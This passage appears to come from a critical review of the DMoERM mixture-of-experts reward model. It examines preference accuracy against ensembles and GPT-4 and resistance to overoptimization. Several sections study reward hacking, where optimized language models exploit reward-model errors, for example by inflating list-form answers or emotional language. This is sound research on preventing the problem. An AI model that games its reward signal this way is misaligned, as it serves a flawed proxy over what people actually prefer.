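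It is also unclear what heads learned in this way represent. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* reports a test on Reddit questions from four subject areas. Each expert was labeled with the area most common among the examples routed to it most strongly, and its purity was the share of such examples in the test set that came from that area. Average purity was 60.8% for a conventional mixture and 50.3% for MiCRo, and both routers spread their weight almost evenly across experts.

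Three additions to the training loss raised purity to 84.8%. They rewarded concentrated routing for each prompt, balanced use of the experts overall, and differences between the experts' preferences. Accuracy fell to 70.2%, compared with 72.9% for the conventional mixture and 70.7% for a single scoring head. On a larger dataset, accuracy fell by only about one point.

The resulting experts specialize mainly in kinds of prompt, such as competition mathematics or requests for advice, so they are more like DMoERM's outer layer than its capability experts. CoCo's descriptions are closer to qualities of answers; one expert, for instance, favoured correcting false premises. But three of the 20 experts in that model received the same description, "exact adherence to output-format constraints", and another favoured generic, textbook-style exposition over direct answers. Quan's hand-picked points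 give each expert a distinct and desirable target, even if the labels don't always match it.

Learned experts have a clearer advantage when preferences change. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* gave several models 50 examples of a new preference, such as a liking for humour, and adjusted only how the models weighted their experts. Average accuracy across seven preferences rose by 25.8 points to 72.1% for the sparse mixture, but by only 0.6 points to 42.9% for ArmoRM. The comparison did not include DMoERM. The closest equivalent for DMoERM would be to retrain its aggregation network for each new preference, which Quan did not try.

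## Results: agreement with people and resistance to overoptimization

Quan first measured how often DMoERM agrees with human labels, then used it to optimize a language model's answers and checked whether they really improved.

### The baselines

The simplest baseline is a single reward model trained on the human preference labels. The others are three versions of an ensemble of five reward models. All five members learn from the same data with the same settings, but each has its own random seed, which changes the initial scoring head and the order of the training examples. The versions differ only in how they combine the members' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had already tested the same three rules on ensembles of five:

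mean = (r₁ + … + r₅) / 5

worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, r₅

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance of r₁, …, r₅

The worst-case rule protects against overestimation as long as at least one member scores a bad answer correctly. The uncertainty-weighted rule lowers the score when the members disagree, and λ sets by how much.

Suppose the members give one answer 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, and all five give another answer 0.6. The first answer scores higher under the mean rule, 0.64 to 0.60, and the second scores higher under the worst-case rule, 0.6 to 0.3. With λ at 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted rule gives the first answer about 0.62, which is still above 0.6. If the rule subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, the first answer would get 0.55 and rank below the second. It is unclear which version Quan used, because the formula has the variance but the results table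 labels the method "mean minus std". Quan doesn't report λ either. These choices probably made little difference to accuracy, since the three ensembles score within 0.2 points of each other overall at every model size.

Stronger ensembles than these are known. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models with different seeds and built reward models on them. They then chose summaries by best-of-n sampling and compared them with the original model's summaries. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen summaries won 90% of the time for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for one with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% for an average single model. Few developers can afford to pretrain five models, so Quan's choice of the cheaper kind of ensemble is reasonable.

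The worst-case baseline may also be at a disadvantage because each member's scores can have a different offset on each prompt. The lowest score may simply come from the member with the lowest offset. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss to prevent this. Quan shifts each model's average score to zero, which doesn't correct differences in offset on individual prompts.

### Preference accuracy

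Quan also tested the version of GPT-4 available in January 2024. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, and Quan repeated the requests until the two verdicts matched. The table shows the results for the 1.8-billion-parameter base model. Each row includes the best of the three ensembles and GPT-4's score with one worked example in the prompt.

| Category | Single model | Best ensemble | GPT-4 | DMoERM |
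|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text creation | 58.1% | 63.6% | 61.4% | 71.9% |
| Roleplay | 57.6% | 62.3% | 59.9% | 68.2% |
| Objective knowledge questions | 60.4% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 73.8% |
| Subjective knowledge questions | 62.0% | 66.5% | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Chitchat | 54.3% | 59.1% | 58.4% | 66.4% |
| Others | 54.4% | 56.7% | 61.7% | 63.0% |
| Overall | 58.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 70.7% |

Quan claims an improvement of 6 to 8 percentage points over other methods. This is accurate for the five main categories, where DMoERM leads its closest competitor by 5.9 to 8.3 points. In the "others" category, it leads GPT-4 by only 1.3 points. If a tenth of that category's 709 items were in the test set, with one pair each, the standard error would be about 6 points, so this lead could easily be chance.

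The comparison with GPT-4 is the least informative. The trained models learned from thousands of examples of these annotators' preferences, while GPT-4 was given at most one. GPT-4 is also three years old, so its score is weak evidence of how well current language models could perform as judges.

Larger base models help every method by about the same amount. DMoERM rises to 72.1% at 7 billion parameters and 73.2% at 14 billion, and the best ensembles rise to 63.6% and 65.1%. With the smallest base, DMoERM still scores well above the 60.5% of a single 14-billion-parameter model. It probably needs less computation too, since six passes through a 1.8-billion-parameter model involve about 11 billion parameters in total.

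Quan attributes the modest gains from scale partly to noisy labels, which make progress difficult near 70%, and also suggests that the dataset is too small to train the larger models fully. The second explanation fits the results better, because the best ensemble starts 8 points lower than DMoERM but gains the same 2.5 points between the smallest and largest base models.

Some of DMoERM's scores are higher than the 74% agreement between annotators. For example, the 14-billion-parameter version scores 77.0% on subjective knowledge questions. This is possible because the test uses the labels the annotators settled on after discussion. If each discussion ended with one annotator's choice, the average annotator agreed with the final label on 87% of pairs, which is the 74% where both initially agreed plus half of the remaining 26%.

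That figure is inflated because the annotators helped decide the labels. Under the independent-error model used earlier, a new annotator of the same quality would match the final labels 74% of the time if the discussions were no better than chance, and 83% if they always reached the right answer. DMoERM may therefore be close to the level of one more human annotator, but agreement above 74% is possible.

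### Extra labels as a rival explanation

DMoERM is the only method in the comparison that learns from ERNIE Bot's capability labels, up to six for each pair of answers. Quan says that all the methods use the same dataset, but this is true only of the prompts, answers and human labels. DMoERM's lead of about 8 points could come from its structure, the extra labels, or both.

GPT-4's low scores suggest that copying a language model's overall verdicts would not be enough to reach 70.7%. Its separate verdicts on qualities such as empathy or logic may be more useful once a network has learned how people weigh them. ERNIE Bot may also be closer than GPT-4 to these annotators' standards, since Baidu was involved in Quan's project. If Baidu trained ERNIE Bot on judgements by the same annotators, or by people following similar guidelines, ERNIE Bot's labels would give DMoERM a second source of information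 about the standards behind the test labels.

Quan partly addresses the problem by comparing the methods on equal amounts of annotation. DMoERM without the outer layer needs six labels per pair, one for overall preference and five for capabilities, so Quan trained it on a random sixth of the data and the other methods on all of it.

| Base model | Single model, all data | Best ensemble, all data | DMoERM without outer layer, one sixth of the data |
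|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 58.2% | 62.6% | 64.1% |
| 7 billion | 59.2% | 63.6% | 65.3% |
| 14 billion | 60.5% | 65.1% | 66.5% |

DMoERM still scores 1.4 to 1.7 points higher. Quan considers the test harsh on DMoERM, because the extra questions slow human annotators only slightly. This result is useful for a team that pays people for every label.

However, the test equalizes only the number of labels. If the capability labels came from ERNIE Bot, as they do in the main experiments, DMoERM still had a source of information that the baselines lacked.

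The baselines may also have gained little from their larger share of human labels. After phase 1, when DMoERM is still an ordinary reward model, it scored 54.8% at the smallest size. Quan describes this as equivalent to a single model trained on a sixth of the data, though it may have been only a tenth, because phase 1 normally uses 60% of what is available. A single model trained on all the data scored only 3.4 points higher. Phases 2 and 3 then raised DMoERM's score by 9.3 points, a large gain from a small dataset, but those phases introduce the new structure and the new labels together.

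Two further experiments would separate the effect of ERNIE Bot's labels from that of DMoERM's structure. One would train a single reward model on those labels as well as the human ones, perhaps with an extra scoring head for each capability point. The other would keep DMoERM's LoRA experts and aggregation network but train every expert on overall human preferences, using different seeds. Neither would need the outer layer, so both should be compared with the 67.0% that DMoERM reaches without it. The labels would explain most of the improvement if the single model came close to that score, and the structure would explain most of it if the experts came close without the labels.

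### Optimization on roleplay

A reward model that predicts preferences accurately can still fail when a language model's answers are optimized for a high score. Quan tested this only on roleplay, so the results concern the inner layer. Qwen-1.8B-Chat wrote the answers, and a larger reward model, called the gold reward model, judged their quality.

For best-of-n sampling, Quan used 500 prompts and values of n up to 60,000. The usual formula for how far this moves the answers from the original model's is

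KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a KL of about 8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for n = 8,000, from 8.99 − 1.00, and about 10 nats for n = 60,000, from 11.00 − 1.00. KL rises slowly with n, so going from 8 to 10 nats takes 7.5 times as many answers. Eisenstein and colleagues treat the formula as an upper bound on the true KL, but this doesn't affect Quan's comparison, because every method chooses from the same number of answers.

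DMoERM's answers got higher gold scores than the ensembles' throughout. Beyond n = 8,000, the gold scores of all three ensembles declined, while DMoERM's remained stable. Few applications would draw thousands of answers to one prompt, so DMoERM's lead at smaller n matters more for ordinary use.

Coste and colleagues had more success with ensembles. They flipped 25% of the training labels and still saw no overoptimization from the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, though the mean rule did overoptimize. All three rules failed in Quan's experiments, perhaps because those went further, to 10 nats, or because they used different data and models.

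Quan also trained the language model with PPO for 3,000 steps against each reward model and averaged the results over three random seeds. DMoERM again got higher gold scores than the ensembles at the same KL. The KL penalty (β = 0.1) may have prevented some overoptimization by itself. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of 0.2 was enough to stop overoptimization even with a single reward model, and the two conservative ensemble rules needed only 0.01. These values aren't directly comparable with Quan's, because a given penalty has more effect when rewards vary less. Quan's best-of-n test is better evidence on overoptimization because it has no KL penalty.

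### How reliable is the gold reward model?

Coste and colleagues used their gold reward model to label the training pairs, so it was the true standard in their experiments by definition. Quan's training labels came from people, so the gold reward model is only another approximation of their preferences. Quan made it by fine-tuning Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward, an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model, on the same task data. If training on that data made both the gold model and the reward model being tested overvalue emotional language, for example, a language model could exploit the error and raise both scores.

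Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this problem. They evaluated the same optimized answers with a large reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

They also found errors that ensembles could not catch because every member shared them. In one experiment, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were in list form. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, roughly 50% of the trained model's answers were. DMoERM's experts learn to judge different qualities, which may make them more varied than ensemble members, but they all start from the same phase 1 model and learn from the same labeller.

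Quan doesn't report the gold reward model's accuracy, and it may be lower than DMoERM's. In Quan's tests on roleplay, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 58.7% and DMoERM with the 1.8-billion-parameter base scored 68.2%, so a larger model isn't necessarily more accurate. The gold model could score higher than 58.7%, because Quan fine-tuned it from Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward, which was already a reward model.

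The gold reward model's scores for the ensembles declined, so these scores can show some overoptimization. An error that the gold model shared with all the methods would probably raise all their scores. The ranking of the methods is therefore more believable than the conclusion that DMoERM had no overoptimization.

### People and GPT-4 as judges

As a more direct test, Quan asked annotators to rank the methods' answers to 100 prompts at three points in each optimization run. DMoERM's win rate against the ensembles rose from each point to the next, reaching about 87% for best-of-n sampling and 68% for PPO. With 100 prompts, the 95% margins of error are roughly 7 and 9 points, so both win rates are clearly above 50%.

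This is Quan's best evidence that DMoERM produces better answers, but it may not cover the range where the ensembles declined. The paper gives the best-of-n checkpoints as n = 30, 1,000 and 6,000. At n = 6,000, KL is about 7.7, just before the ensembles start to decline. The 6,000 could be a misprint for 60,000, the value Quan used for the sample answers. If 6,000 is correct, people never checked the claim that DMoERM stays stable while the ensembles get worse.

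The sample answers, all to the earlier dim sum prompt, are only mildly helpful as evidence. The prompt looks more like text creation than roleplay. PPO with the single reward model produces a long paragraph that compares the smell to a shy young woman. The worst-case ensemble's answer is shorter but uses "over and over again" twice. DMoERM's is tidier but still has two elaborate sentences. Quan plausibly sees signs of overoptimization in the other methods' answers, but one prompt cannot show how common such signs are.

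Quan also ran PPO with AlignBench, a public Chinese benchmark, to see whether the advantage holds on unfamiliar prompts. In one experiment, the reward models were trained on Quan's dataset, while PPO and the final test used different sets of AlignBench prompts. In the other, PPO used prompts from Quan's dataset and only the final test used AlignBench. GPT-4 judged the answers. In both experiments, DMoERM's win rate over the ensembles rose during training. It rose faster at first when PPO used prompts from Quan's dataset, and more steadily when PPO used AlignBench.

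These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and DMoERM without the outer layer, so they don't test how the router handles unfamiliar prompts. Quan calls GPT-4 a naturally fair referee with the best ability to judge the answers. GPT-4 was not used to train the reward models, so it is less likely than the gold reward model to share their errors. But on Quan's data, it agreed with human labels only about 60% of the time.

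### A later warning about sparse experts

*UMM-RM*, the 2025 paper on merging experts mentioned earlier, casts some doubt on whether a mixture of experts resists reward hacking by itself. It compares reward models before and after their experts are merged into an ordinary model. Before merging, each layer has eight experts and a router that chooses among them for every token, or piece of text. One expert is always active.

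The base model was TinyLlama-1.1B, and PPO ran for 3,000 steps without a KL penalty. With a standard reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With four or six chosen experts active, the merged models consistently achieved higher gold scores than the unmerged ones. The paper concludes that sparse mixtures alone do not reliably suppress reward hacking. Even with merging, the gold score declined slightly late in training.

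This difference barely showed in preference accuracy. With six chosen experts, the merged model was only 0.6 to 1.4 points more accurate than the unmerged one on three test sets. DMoERM's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves under optimization.

*UMM-RM* attributes this to the router, which may keep choosing the same few experts for certain inputs, so that the language model can exploit their mistakes. *UMM-RM* did not test DMoERM, but the risk seems smaller there because the inner layer always uses every expert and the router is meant to classify the prompt, which the language model cannot change. The aggregation network could still rely heavily on one expert. The reward models in the *UMM-RM* experiments were also weak, and the standard one scored 44.6% on a test of helpfulness, worse than guessing.

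*UMM-RM* mentions Quan's design when it objects to the amount of computation needed to run mixture-of-experts reward models, which it calls a key barrier to large-scale use. The objection is fair, particularly for best-of-n sampling. Choosing from 60,000 roleplay answers takes 360,000 passes through the base model, though an ensemble of five reward models needs nearly as many.

No other group appears to have published a replication of DMoERM as of December 2026. Quan's code runs on a single Nvidia A100 processor with 80 GB of memory, so hardware is unlikely to be the main obstacle.
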